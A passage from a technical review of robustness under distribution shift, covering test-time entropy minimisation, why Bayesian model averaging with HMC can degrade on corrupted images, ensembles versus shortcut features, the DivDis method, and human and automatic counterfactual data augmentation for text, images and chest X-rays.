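Lowering entropy therefore pushes a positive logit up and a negative one down, whether or not the answer is right. An input's own entropy term can't reverse its predicted label, so a wrong answer changes only if other inputs move the shared weights in the right direction. This is more likely when most answers are already right. In the cow example, entropy doesn't help because the two rules are equally confident about a cow on sand. Their entropies are equal, so the odds stay at 9 to 1 for the background rule.

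Zhou and Levine's experiments include several such failures. Running TENT for five passes instead of one over corrupted CIFAR-100 images raised accuracy from 62.5% to 63.5% but worsened the ECE from 22.8% to 25.9%. When they adapted whole networks on ImageNet without the posterior term, accuracy fell close to zero on many corruptions. A network can reach zero entropy by giving every image the same label with full confidence. Even with the posterior term, BACS had almost zero accuracy on images with the most severe change in contrast.

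The posterior term can also hold the weights too close to their starting point. When networks trained on photographs of house numbers were adapted to handwritten digits, ten passes of BACS reached 86.3% accuracy, while the same method without the posterior term reached 93.0%. The best strength for the term therefore depends on the shift. For ImageNet, Zhou and Levine tuned it on labeled images with four additional kinds of corruption, but a user facing an unknown shift would not have such labeled images.

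*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) recommends entropy minimisation and recalibrated batch normalisation to restore a selective classifier's accuracy under shift, alongside statistical tests for shift and reweighting of the training data. Adapting the model raises its confidence in right and wrong answers alike, so a deferral threshold chosen beforehand will let more of both through. The operator has to set a new threshold afterwards, preferably using some labelled cases from the new distribution.

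## When the Bayesian average makes predictions worse

Every practical method described so far replaces the posterior with an approximation that is easier to compute, and several of them improve predictions under shift. A more accurate approximation does not necessarily improve those predictions further. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) found that their most careful approximation beat a deep ensemble on ordinary photographs but did worse on corrupted ones.

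### A closer approximation with lower accuracy

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) to sample the weights of a ResNet-20, with about 41,000 CIFAR-10 photographs as training data. Each sample took about 70,000 gradient calculations over the whole training set. Three separate chains produced 720 networks and took as much computation as 60 million epochs of ordinary training. The paper used neither random augmentation nor batch normalisation with any method, to keep the posterior well defined.

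The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images and on 16 kinds of corruption, averaged over five strengths. The last column gives the share of corrupted images on which a method and HMC predicted the same class. HMC's own entry in that column compares one chain with the other two. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Accuracy: ordinary images | Accuracy: corrupted images | Agreement with HMC: corrupted images |
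|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6 | 70.9 | 86.0 |
| One ordinary network | 83.4 | 71.0 | 72.0 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5 | 77.0 | 79.3 |
| Mean-field inference | 86.5 | 75.4 | 75.5 |
| SGLD | 89.3 | 78.8 | 78.0 |
| SGLD with momentum | 89.4 | 78.2 | 79.0 |
| The same, cyclical learning rate | 89.6 | 76.4 | 80.9 |
| The same, cyclical and preconditioned | 87.5 | 73.4 | 79.7 |

HMC's 6.2-point advantage over one ordinary network disappeared on corrupted images, where the deep ensemble was 6.1 points more accurate than HMC. Among the four SGLD variants, the two that agreed most with HMC on corrupted images were also the least accurate. But this pattern did not hold for every method, since the ordinary network agreed with HMC least and was about as inaccurate as those two variants.

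The average also hides large differences between corruptions. On the most heavily pixelated images, in which a person could still recognise the objects, HMC's accuracy was 44% and the MAP solution's was 69%. HMC's uncertainty was still useful for telling CIFAR-10 pictures from photographs of house numbers, with an AUROC of 0.88 compared with 0.85 for the deep ensemble. So a posterior can help detect unfamiliar objects even if it classifies degraded pictures of familiar ones poorly.

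One objection is that the sampled chains may not represent the true posterior. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that no test can rule this out, because a sampler may never find a region that holds most of the probability. They compared the variation within each chain with the variation across all chains; the two should be about equal if every chain covers the same distribution. They were close for 91% of the predicted probabilities on ordinary test images but far apart for some of the weights, so the chains had sampled different regions of weight space.

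That check used ordinary images, but the question here is about corrupted ones. One chain chose the same class as the other two on 94% of ordinary images but only 86% of corrupted ones. Some of this drop is expected, since corrupted images are harder, but the exact posterior average could still score somewhat differently from 70.9%. This objection is less serious because a follow-up paper gives a mathematical reason to expect poor robustness from the exact posterior.

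### Weights that the training data do not constrain

The explanation comes from Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. It starts with a fully connected network for the handwritten digits of MNIST. A hidden unit in the first layer multiplies each pixel value x by a weight w, adds a bias b, and applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero:

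$$h=\max\Bigl(0,\; b+\sum_i x_i w_i\Bigr).$$

Many pixels near the edge of the picture are black, with value 0, in every training image. Let pixel k be one of them. The product of x_k and w_k is then zero whatever the weight is, so w_k has no effect on the likelihood. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior splits into two factors:

$$p(w\mid D)=p(w_{-k}\mid D)\;p(w_k),$$

where w₋ₖ stands for all the other weights. The data have taught the network nothing about w_k, and its posterior is the same as its prior.

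This is harmless as long as the pixel stays black. If a corruption brightens it, the MAP solution is unaffected, because the most probable value of w_k under a Gaussian prior centred on zero is zero. But each network drawn from the posterior multiplies the new pixel value by a random number.

The effect adds up over many pixels. Suppose 100 such pixels change from 0 to 1, and the prior on each weight has a standard deviation of 0.1, as in the MNIST experiments. The hidden unit receives the sum of 100 independent random weights, whose standard deviation is

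$$\sqrt{100\times 0.1^2}=1 .$$

If the unit's input was 0 before the corruption, its output was also 0. Its average output across the sampled networks is now

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0,\varepsilon)]=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx 0.40,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

The noise has a mean of zero, but ReLU removes the negative half of it, so averaging doesn't cancel it as it would in a linear model. Izmailov and colleagues show that in Bayesian linear regression the average prediction equals the MAP prediction, and the random weights only widen the error bars.

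The shift in the average understates the damage, because each hidden unit in a sampled network has its own random error, and the later layers process all these errors together. Under some technical conditions, Izmailov and colleagues prove that if the pixel is bright enough, a sampled network's prediction depends only on its random weights and not on the rest of the image. In their first paper, they had already measured the accuracy of individual networks on MNIST digits with strong noise added, which was about 60% for an ordinary network and about 20% for a single HMC sample.

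### From black pixels to any linear dependence

The argument about always-black pixels, which would be easy to remove from a dataset, also holds whenever the training inputs obey an exact linear relation. Suppose two neighbouring pixels always have equal values in training. Only the sum of their weights then affects the hidden unit, and the difference between the weights keeps its prior distribution. The MAP solution makes the two weights equal because that minimises the penalty for a given sum. If noise makes the pixels differ, their difference doesn't affect the MAP network's output but has a random effect on the output of each sampled network.

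In general, suppose every training input satisfies

$$\sum_i c_i x_i=c_0,\qquad c_0^2+\sum_i c_i^2=1 ,$$

and the prior gives every first-layer weight and bias an independent Gaussian with standard deviation α. The combination

$$w^c=\sum_i c_i w_i-c_0 b$$

then keeps its prior distribution, while the MAP solution sets it to zero. If a test input violates the relation by an amount δ, the unit receives random noise with standard deviation αδ. The 100 bright pixels fit this formula, since together they move the input by a distance of 10 in a direction that the training data never vary in, and 0.1 × 10 = 1.

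Izmailov and colleagues tested this prediction with principal components, which are directions in input space sorted by how much the data vary along them. In the directions with almost no variation, the HMC weights had nearly the same spread as the prior, and the MAP weights were close to zero. They then added noise to the test digits along selected directions. Noise along the 50 directions with the least variation worsened the HMC average's predictions but hardly affected the MAP solution's. Noise along the 50 with the most variation affected both about equally.

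A small training set guarantees linear dependencies among the input features. Fifty MNIST images leave at least 735 independent directions unconstrained in the 785-dimensional space of each first-layer hidden unit's weights and bias, and even ordinary new digits will differ from the training images in those directions. With 50 training images, HMC reached 53.4% accuracy and the MAP solution 66.4%. With 100, HMC reached 65.4% and MAP 74.3%, and with 1,000 both reached about 90%.

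Convolutional networks reuse each weight across the whole image, so a black pixel at the edge does not leave any weight unconstrained. But a convolutional filter acts like a small fully connected layer applied to every patch of the image. The training data would therefore leave some combination of a 5 by 5 filter's weights unconstrained if the 25 pixels of every training patch obeyed the same linear relation. Many patches nearly obey one, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values.

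This also implies that noise should be among the most harmful corruptions, because it changes each pixel separately and breaks relations between neighbouring pixels. Moving a digit sideways should do less harm, since it produces much the same patches in other places. In the convolutional MNIST experiments, HMC had trouble with noise but was competitive on shifted, rotated, sheared and rescaled digits. It was also nearly 20 percentage points less accurate than the MAP solution when the test images changed from handwritten digits to house numbers.

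The follow-up used small networks because HMC needs so much computation. Izmailov and colleagues expect the analysis to apply to deeper networks, since the ResNet-20 was also most vulnerable to noise and blur. Their experiments do not show how much of the ResNet-20's 25-point loss on pixelated images comes from unconstrained weights. Pixelation is a less clear case than noise because it smooths an image within each block but adds sharp edges between blocks.

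### Why cheaper methods escape

Deep ensembles avoid the problem because every member approximates a MAP solution. If the training data don't constrain a weight, their gradient for it is zero, and only weight decay changes it. If weight decay removes 0.01% of the weight at each step, less than 1% of its starting value remains after 50,000 steps. The brightened pixels therefore have almost no effect on the predictions of ten members trained this way, or on the average of those predictions.

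This protection depends on how the members are trained. Without weight decay, an unconstrained weight stays at its random starting value, which is usually small. In further MNIST experiments, Izmailov and colleagues found that networks trained without weight decay were still fairly robust, but larger starting values made them less accurate on most corruptions. An ensemble trained from large random weights without decay should therefore have much the same weakness as the exact posterior.

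SWAG fits its Gaussian to snapshots from late in training, when weight decay has already made the unconstrained weights small and nearly constant, so its samples vary little in those directions. Monte Carlo dropout removes units from a network whose output already doesn't depend on the broken relation, and the output of the remaining network generally doesn't depend on it either.

Mean-field variational inference avoids this problem only in part. If a pixel is always black, the best independent Gaussian for its weight is the prior itself, so the method has the same fault as HMC. If two pixels are always equal, the method tends to understate the uncertainty of their correlated weights, which helps by keeping the difference between the weights small.

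The accuracies of the fully connected MNIST network, in percent, are consistent with this.

| Test digits | MAP solution | Mean-field inference | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.5 | 97.9 | 98.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6 | 62.5 | 43.2 |
| Motion blur | 86.7 | 82.2 | 82.1 |
| Changed scale | 77.6 | 70.5 | 69.5 |
| Changed brightness | 50.6 | 68.9 | 22.3 |
| Added stripe | 34.1 | 47.7 | 34.8 |
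| Outlines only | 68.0 | 70.0 | 63.3 |

SGLD's accuracy is harder to explain. Its noise should eventually spread the unconstrained weights over the prior too, yet it was the most accurate method on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Either its runs did not fully explore the values those weights could take, or unconstrained weights only partly explain the ResNet-20 results.

Izmailov and colleagues suggest that when an approximate method improves results on corrupted data, the improvement may be a sign that it approximates the posterior poorly. The ensemble gains in accuracy are real, but they are therefore weak evidence that Bayesian inference itself makes a network robust.

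### Changing the prior

If unconstrained weights keep their prior, a better prior should repair the damage. The standard prior gives every first-layer weight the same variance. Izmailov and colleagues propose EmpCov, short for "empirical covariance", which makes the variance depend on how much the training inputs vary:

$$p(w^{1})=\mathcal{N}(0,\;\alpha\Sigma+\epsilon I).$$

Here w¹ is the vector of weights into a first-layer unit, Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, α now sets the scale, and ε is a small positive constant. The prior variance is ασ² + ε in a direction where the inputs have variance σ², and ε in a direction where they do not vary. With ε = 0.0001 (an illustrative value), the 100 brightened pixels would add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, and the average output of the ReLU unit would be 0.04 instead of 0.40. Computing this prior requires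 the training inputs but not their labels. For a convolutional layer, Σ is the covariance of the image patches.

EmpCov made HMC competitive with deep ensembles for the fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. For a convolutional network on MNIST, it raised accuracy from 32.7% to 58.3% under Gaussian noise and from 90.7% to 96.5% under impulse noise, which turns random pixels black or white.

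The EmpCov prior did little for the same network when the digits became brighter or foggy. These corruptions add roughly the same amount c to every pixel, which shifts a filter's output by c times the sum of its weights. If that sum is strongly negative, the ReLU function sets the whole output to zero. A prior that pulls the sum of each filter's weights towards zero greatly improved accuracy on bright and foggy digits, but it did not help with Gaussian noise. The user therefore has to know something about the coming shift to choose between the two priors. On CIFAR-10, HMC with EmpCov was still worse than the MAP solution when the contrast changed.

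Another limitation of EmpCov is that it allows larger weights on features that vary more, whether or not they are useful. Izmailov and colleagues give the example of digits written on different wallpapers. If the wallpaper varies more than the digits, EmpCov would allow large weights on the wallpaper and restrict those on the digits.

They also tested EmpCov on Shift-MNIST, a version of MNIST in which ten added pixels reveal the label during training and are switched off in the test. With the fully connected network, EmpCov lowered HMC's accuracy from 90.8% to 87.0%. With the convolutional network, it left accuracy at 64%, compared with 49% for the MAP solution and 73% for a deep ensemble. The added pixels vary a lot and predict the label perfectly, so the training data do constrain the weights here, but in favour of the wrong feature.

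### When every network learns the same shortcut

An average also fails, with almost no warning, when nearly all its models label animals by their background. How often this happens depends on how often separate training runs learn the same shortcut.

Averaging strengthens whichever feature most training runs learn. Suppose each run independently has the same chance of learning a shortcut, the shortcut always misleads at test time, and all networks are equally confident. If the chance is 30%, a single network is right 70% of the time and a majority vote of nine networks is right 90% of the time. If the chance is 70%, those figures fall to 30% and 10%.

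Hidayat's bachelor's thesis, *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2026), measured this on artificial images. Each image showed a black MNIST digit in front of a CIFAR-10 photograph. Each digit had its own set of N backgrounds, so a network could label every training image by memorising backgrounds, though a larger N made this harder. In the main test, Hidayat swapped the backgrounds between digits. He trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, with a squared-error loss and compared single networks with ensembles of eight.

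With one or two backgrounds per digit, the networks almost always predicted the digit paired with the background in training, and averaging did not help. With four backgrounds, the ensemble raised accuracy from 37.5% to 42.1%. With eight, it raised accuracy from 71.3% to 88.4%, although the 95% interval for this gain runs from 8 to 27 points. With 32 or more backgrounds, single networks already had accuracy above 91%.

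With eight backgrounds, the share of answers that followed the background fell from 26.9% to 16.3%. Adding members doesn't change how each one was trained, so this drop must come from errors cancelling in the average.

The benefit was much smaller with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, peaking at 5.3 points with 16 backgrounds. With eight backgrounds, Hidayat's figures imply an accuracy of about 38% for one network and 37% for the ensemble. Larger networks also relied on the shortcut for longer, probably because they could memorise more backgrounds. Two residual networks with three and six times as many weights as LeNet reached only 13% and 27% accuracy with eight backgrounds.

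The ensemble did better on new backgrounds than on familiar ones paired with the wrong digit. With four backgrounds per digit, it raised accuracy on new backgrounds from 45.7% to 67.6%. A plausible reason is that the networks respond to a new background in different ways, so their errors cancel, whereas a familiar background leads them all to the same wrong digit. That would also fit the ensemble's large gain on Shift-MNIST, where the shortcut was missing from the test images rather than misleading.

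All these results come from small networks and an artificial shortcut that was perfectly reliable in training. Larger experiments on bird photographs give a similar result for the most severe case.

### Training networks to disagree

Separate random starts may not produce different explanations, because every network has the same bias towards simple features. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, therefore make disagreement part of the training objective. Their method, DivDis, needs labelled training data and unlabelled inputs from the new distribution. It trains one network with several output layers, called heads, that share all the earlier layers. The heads have to fit the training labels while giving unrelated answers on the unlabelled inputs. The objective to minimise is

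$$\sum_i L(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\ne j}I(\hat y_i;\hat y_j)+\lambda_2\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\bigr).$$

L is the ordinary training loss of head f_i. The mutual information I measures how much one head's prediction ŷ_i on an unlabelled input reveals about another's. The KL term keeps the overall proportions of a head's predictions close to an expected distribution p(y), so that a head cannot minimize the mutual information by giving every unlabelled input the same label. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the relative weights of the terms.

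Mutual information is a better target than plain disagreement. Suppose the unlabelled pictures show cows and camels on grass and sand, with all four combinations equally common. Two heads that both use the background always agree, and their mutual information is 0.693 nats. If one of them gave the opposite answer every time, the two would disagree on every picture, but both would still be using the background and their mutual information would still be 0.693 nats. A head that uses shape and a head that uses the background agree on half the pictures, and their mutual information is zero.

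DivDis then ranks the unlabelled inputs by how much the heads' predictions differ. A person labels the top few, and DivDis keeps the head that gets the most right. Lee and colleagues normally used two heads and 16 labels. If nobody can label new inputs, a person can instead look at a map of the image regions each head relies on and pick the head that relies on the right object.

They tested the method on Waterbirds after removing every training image with an unusual background. The table shows worst-group accuracy (%) for each method with two heads or networks.

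| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 34.8 |
| Method of Teney and colleagues (2021) | 33.4 |
| Deep ensemble, best member chosen with labels | 36.0 |
| DivDis | 82.4 |

The ensemble did about as well as the single network that Roder and Schweighofer trained without the unusual images. Choosing the better of its two members hardly helped, so neither had learned to rely on the bird. The gain from DivDis must therefore come mainly from how it trains the heads, not from the extra labels.

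The method of Teney and colleagues also aims for diversity, by requiring members to respond to different features of a pretrained network. Lee and colleagues used their own implementation of it. They also mention a method by Pagliardini and colleagues (2022) that trains members one after another with a penalty for agreeing on unlabelled inputs, but they report no comparison with it.

With four labels from the new distribution, DivDis did better than two methods given 128 labels, one that added the labelled images to the training set and one that retrained only the last layer. Roder and Schweighofer trained on images with swapped backgrounds and got even higher accuracy, about 92%, in a similar test. But their method requires someone to know beforehand that the background is the problem, whereas DivDis can find a competing explanation that nobody has named.

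Results on other datasets are mixed. On tumour patches from a new hospital, DivDis reached 90.4%, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that use unlabelled images. Because batch normalisation causes much of the loss on this dataset, some of the gain may come from training on slides with different staining.

The original versions of Waterbirds and CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, contain some exceptions to the spurious correlation. Lee and colleagues compared DivDis on these datasets with Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to training examples that a first network got wrong. When the user could tune each method on worst-group accuracy, Just Train Twice was slightly ahead on Waterbirds (86.7% against 85.6%) and far ahead on CelebA (81.1% against 55.0%). When the user could tune only on average accuracy, DivDis was ahead on both Waterbirds (81.0% against 62.5%)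 and CelebA (55.0% against 40.6%). DivDis is therefore most useful when nobody has recorded which examples contain the spurious feature.

DivDis also depends on what the unlabelled data contain. If 90% of the unlabelled pictures showed cows on grass or camels on sand, in equal numbers, the shape head and the background head would have a mutual information of 0.368 nats. The objective would penalise this correct pair and might favour heads that use less meaningful features. If all the pictures fit this pattern, the two heads would make identical predictions on them, and the method could not distinguish the heads.

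The heads in DivDis are not samples from a posterior, because DivDis is designed to find competing explanations, however improbable they are under the prior. Averaging a head that relies on shape with one that relies on background would give a cow on sand a probability near 0.5 of being a cow. That average would usefully signal that the heads disagree, but it wouldn't settle how to classify the image, so DivDis keeps only one head.

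The method also assumes that more than one explanation fits the training data almost equally well. This assumption fails for the skin-lesion classifier that relied on doctors' ink marks, so the first term of the objective would push every head towards using the marks.

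## Making counterfactual examples

Someone who suspects that the network uses ink marks as a shortcut can edit the skin-lesion photographs. They can erase the marks around cancerous lesions or draw marks around harmless ones, while keeping the diagnoses the same. The edited photographs give the network evidence against the shortcut, which the original set didn't provide. Each edit has to change only the marks, and both people and programs sometimes fail at this.

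### Label-flipping and label-preserving edits

Researchers use "counterfactual" for both edits that change an example's label (label-flipping) and edits that keep it (label-preserving). If most reviews of horror films in a dataset are negative, genre predicts the reviewer's opinion.

| | Film review | Photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "This horror film is dull." (negative) | Cow on grass ("cow") |
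| Label-flipping edit | "This horror film is gripping." (positive) | Camel on grass ("camel") |
| Label-preserving edit | "This romantic film is dull." (negative) | Cow on sand ("cow") |

Either edit weakens the link between genre and opinion, which should make a network rely on genre less.

To flip a label, an editor must know what makes a review positive but does not have to know that genre is misleading. The rest of the review keeps its spurious features, including any that nobody has noticed, so those features now appear with both labels. To preserve the label and change a spurious feature instead, the editor must identify that feature in advance. Most people can reverse the opinion in a review, so label-flipping edits are common in language research. In photographs, replacing a background is usually easier than turning a cow into a convincing camel.

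### Paying people to rewrite text

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to reverse the opinion in IMDb film reviews. Workers had to make the text fit the new label, keep it coherent, and avoid unnecessary changes. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" in a description of a scene in a sports film and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Others added sarcasm or presented a fact as something the film had only promised.

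Kaushik and colleagues left out the longest fifth of the reviews, drew 2,500 of the rest and gave each to two workers. They inspected every revision over four weeks and rejected about 2%, either as spam or because the opinion had not changed. For 60 reviews, neither revision was acceptable. They split the remaining 2,440 pairs into training (1,707), validation (245) and test (488) sets. Of the positions that either worker changed in a review, both changed only about a quarter.

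The other task was natural language inference, in which a classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For example, a premise that places some students in a lecture hall entails the hypothesis that they are indoors. One worker changed this hypothesis to put the students on a soccer field, which contradicts the premise. Workers revised the premise and the hypothesis separately, once for each of the two other labels, so each original pair produced four new ones. Three other workers checked each new pair, and about 9% of the data was discarded. The training set contained 6,664 revised pairs.

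Workers took about five minutes to revise a review and about four to revise a sentence. They received $0.65 per revision and $0.15 per check. The total cost was $10,778, or about 94 cents for each revised example in the final datasets.

Kaushik and colleagues then trained classifiers on original reviews, revised reviews or both, and tested each classifier on both kinds of review. The table gives accuracy in percent for a linear classifier that uses word frequencies, a small recurrent network (Bi-LSTM) and BERT, a pretrained language model.

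| Training reviews | Linear: original | Linear: revised | Bi-LSTM: original | Bi-LSTM: revised | BERT: original | BERT: revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 79.3 | 55.7 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3 | 91.2 | 62.5 | 89.1 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 80.4 | 59.6 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7 | 87.3 | 81.5 | 92.0 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
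| 19,000 original | 87.8 | 60.9 | 86.3 | 68.0 | 93.2 | 88.3 |
| 19,000 original, 1,700 revised | 87.8 | 76.2 | 88.7 | 79.5 | 93.2 | 93.9 |

The linear classifier trained on 1,700 originals was no better than chance on revised reviews, and training it on eleven times as many originals raised that accuracy by only ten points. It relied on words such as "romantic" and "horror", which the workers had no reason to edit. In the combined set, these words appear about equally often with both labels, so they no longer help predict the label. With the training set size held fixed, replacing half of the originals with revisions lowered the linear classifier's accuracy on original reviews by 1.4 points and raised it on revised ones by 33. BERT had much less room to improve, probably because its pretraining had included text in which those patterns do not hold.

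The gains on revised reviews partly reflect the workers' habits. The words workers most often inserted to make a review positive included "great", "good" and "best", and the same pool of workers wrote the test revisions. The linear classifier scored 91.2% when trained and tested on revisions and 80.0% when trained and tested on originals, so the revised reviews were evidently easier to classify.

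Reviews from other sources are a better test. Training on the combined set instead of 3,400 originals raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets, and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. One of the five classifiers, a recurrent network built on pretrained word representations, did slightly worse on Amazon reviews with the combined set (78.4%, down from 79.1%).

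In the inference task, BERT trained on 8,300 original pairs scored 77.8% on original pairs and 44.6% on pairs with a revised premise. When trained on a mixture of 8,300 original and revised pairs, it scored 73.5% and 64.6%. The revised pairs also made a known shortcut, guessing the answer from the hypothesis alone, less effective. A network that saw only hypotheses reached 60.2% accuracy after training on the original pairs and 44.0% after training on the mixture. Always giving the most common label would score 34.7%.

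### Editing text automatically

The automatic method that takes the least effort is substituting words from a list. Kaushik and colleagues describe how Lu and colleagues (2018) swapped each gendered word for its counterpart, for example changing "he" to "she" in a sentence about a doctor who ran because he was late. The swap preserves the label in any task where gender should not matter, and a program can apply it to millions of sentences.

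Swapping words from a list can introduce errors because each word is replaced without regard to the rest of the sentence. For example, "her" can correspond to either "him" or "his". Lu and colleagues did not change names, so a sentence about Robert could call him "she". Maudslay and colleagues (2019) added pairs of first names to the list. In Spanish or Hebrew, changing the gender of a noun means changing other words to agree with it, and Zmigrod and colleagues (2019) used a statistical model to find those words.

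Flipping a label by rule is harder, because a program that inserts "not" or substitutes an antonym keeps making the same few edits. *CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape et al., 2022) draws on real text for more variety. It searches a large collection of sentences for one that expresses the opposite opinion, then uses the language model GPT-3 to work words from that sentence into the original review.

An ordinary search engine would return sentences that agree with the review, so the search component needs special training. It represents each text as a vector and measures the similarity of two vectors. For an original text q, a human-written counterfactual p⁺ and several paraphrases p⁻, training minimises

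$$L=-\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,p^+)}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,p^+)}+\sum_j e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,p^-_j)}} .$$

The loss is small when the counterfactual is closer to the original than any paraphrase is. With one paraphrase, the loss is 0.69 if both are equally close and 0.05 if the counterfactual is closer by 3. For film reviews, the training pairs were the 1,700 that Kaushik and colleagues had collected, so the automatic method still depends on human edits.

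The program searches about 8 million sentences from film and Yelp reviews and reduces the results to a list of content words. GPT-3 then receives this list, the review, four worked examples, and the instructions that Kaushik and colleagues had given their workers. Dixit and colleagues added 1,700 edited reviews to the full IMDb training set and fine-tuned the language model DeBERTa on the result. The table compares this with adding 1,700 other texts. SST2 consists of single sentences from film reviews, and the last column uses the revised reviews of Kaushik and colleagues. All figures are accuracies in percent and vary by less than half a point between runs.

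| Texts added | IMDb | Tweets | SST2 | Yelp | Human-revised reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0 | 75.3 | 84.6 | 90.0 | 83.8 |
| Human edits | 91.3 | 75.8 | 88.2 | 91.3 | 88.5 |
| Unedited Amazon reviews | 91.2 | 69.7 | 73.2 | 84.5 | 84.4 |
| Retrieved sentences, unedited | 91.5 | 74.1 | 88.3 | 91.2 | 80.9 |
| GPT-3 edits without retrieval | 91.1 | 75.9 | 88.4 | 92.3 | 86.2 |
| CORE | 91.2 | 78.1 | 90.8 | 92.0 | 86.4 |

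CORE did best on tweets and SST2, where it beat human edits by more than two points. On Yelp, GPT-3 without retrieval did as well as CORE, even though CORE could draw on Yelp sentences. Human edits were best on the human-revised reviews, as one would expect if those reviews reflect the habits of one group of workers.

Dixit and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that about 41% of the edited reviews had the wrong label, as did 40% of the edited inference pairs. They argue that the variety of the edits made up for the errors. The errors probably also did less harm because they were diluted, with about 700 wrong labels in a training set of nearly 27,000 reviews, or 2.6%. In the set of 3,400 reviews that Kaushik and colleagues used, the same 700 errors would be about 20%. GPT-3 is several generations old, and current language models would probably make fewer mistakes with the same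 procedure.

A poorly chosen search can also lower accuracy. HANS is a set of inference pairs designed so that shortcuts such as counting shared words fail. Accuracy on HANS was 68.2% without augmentation and 72.6% with CORE, but it was only 60.5% when plain word matching replaced the trained search and 64.4% with GPT-3 edits made without retrieval.

### Generating pictures from separate parts

For photographs, Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, built a generator from three networks that produce the shape of an object, its texture and its background. The shape network outputs a mask m, with a value near 1 at each pixel of the object and near 0 elsewhere. A fixed formula combines it with the texture f and background b:

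$$x = m\odot f+(1-m)\odot b ,$$

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. If the mask has the outline of a cow, the texture is elephant skin and the background is a beach, the result is a cow-shaped object with elephant skin on a beach.

Training requires no shape or texture labels. Each network starts as a copy of BigGAN, an existing image generator, and extra loss terms specialise it. The texture network has to match small patches taken from inside the mask, which contain little information about the object's outline. The background network has to produce scenes in which a separate program finds no prominent object. During training, all three networks receive the same class, and their combined picture must match one from an ordinary generator. Afterwards, the user chooses a class for each network separately. The 1,000 ImageNet classes allow a billion combinations, and a classifier trained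 to name the class of the shape has to ignore the texture and background. These pictures serve the same purpose as edited training photographs, but the networks generate them from scratch.

*Reproducibility Study of “Counterfactual Generative Networks”* (Bagad, Hilders and colleagues, 2022) repeated the main experiments, mostly with one run each. The simplest test used handwritten digits whose colours or textures matched the digit in training but were random in the test. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

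| Training images | Coloured digits | Coloured digits and backgrounds | Natural textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 37.6 | 10.5 | 10.8 |
| Generated only | 92.3 | 86.5 | 81.4 |
| Both | 95.9 | 85.5 | 62.8 |
| Generated, as first published | 95.1 | 89.0 | 85.7 |

The replication supports the original claim, but adding the original images to the generated ones lowered accuracy on natural textures by almost 19 points. Texture still predicts the label perfectly in the original images, so a network can lower its loss by using texture on those and shape on the generated ones.

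The evidence on photographs is weaker. One test places objects on backgrounds taken from images of the same class or of a random class. According to the original results, training with generated images narrowed the accuracy gap between the two from 7.3 points to 3.3. Most of that narrowing came from a 2.8-point drop in accuracy on matching backgrounds, while accuracy on random backgrounds rose by only 1.2 points.

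Bagad and colleagues describe the generated ImageNet pictures as highly unrealistic, although the shape, texture and background are easy to recognise. With the default settings, training would have taken more than 200 hours on one graphics card. Other settings found in the code reduced this to about 20 hours, compared with the 12 hours Sauer and Geiger claimed. On digits, the masks sometimes collapsed and became useless. The survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) also lists computing requirements and poor generality as drawbacks of building on BigGAN.

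### Changing one variable in a medical scan

In medicine, changing one property of a patient may require changing others. Pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, compresses the lungs, so a chest X-ray edited to remove the fluid should also show larger lungs. It should not show a younger patient, even though patients without effusion are younger on average. Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, compared three ways of deciding what else to change:

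- Deterministic editing changes the chosen variable and holds all the others fixed, including lung volume.
- Undirected editing adjusts every variable that correlates with the chosen one, including age.
- Causal editing follows a diagram drawn in advance, in which age affects effusion and both affect lung volume. It adjusts lung volume but not age.

In each case, an encoder converts the scan into numbers that describe what is particular to it. The program then changes the variables, and a decoder generates a new scan from the numbers and the changed variables. Ibrahim and colleagues compared these counterfactuals with sampled images, for which the decoder generates a scan of a new patient using random numbers instead of numbers encoded from a real scan.

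The experiments used chest X-rays from CheXpert, with training scans selected so that sex was spuriously correlated with effusion. At a bias level of 0.95, for example, 95% of the men were healthy and 95% of the women had effusion. Each generator was trained on these biased data and produced one artificial scan per real one, with the proportions reversed. An effusion classifier was then trained on the real and artificial scans together and tested on unbiased data.

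Counterfactuals did slightly better than sampled images when all the training scans had labels. Averaged over bias levels from 0.5 to 0.95 and the three ways of editing, the classifier's AUROC was 87.0% with counterfactuals, 86.7% with sampled images and 86.2% without augmentation. When only 1% of the scans had labels, sampled images did better, at 80.2% against 78.2% for counterfactuals and 75.4% without augmentation. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off between realism and variety. Counterfactuals look more realistic because they start from real scans, but they are less varied when few scans have labels.

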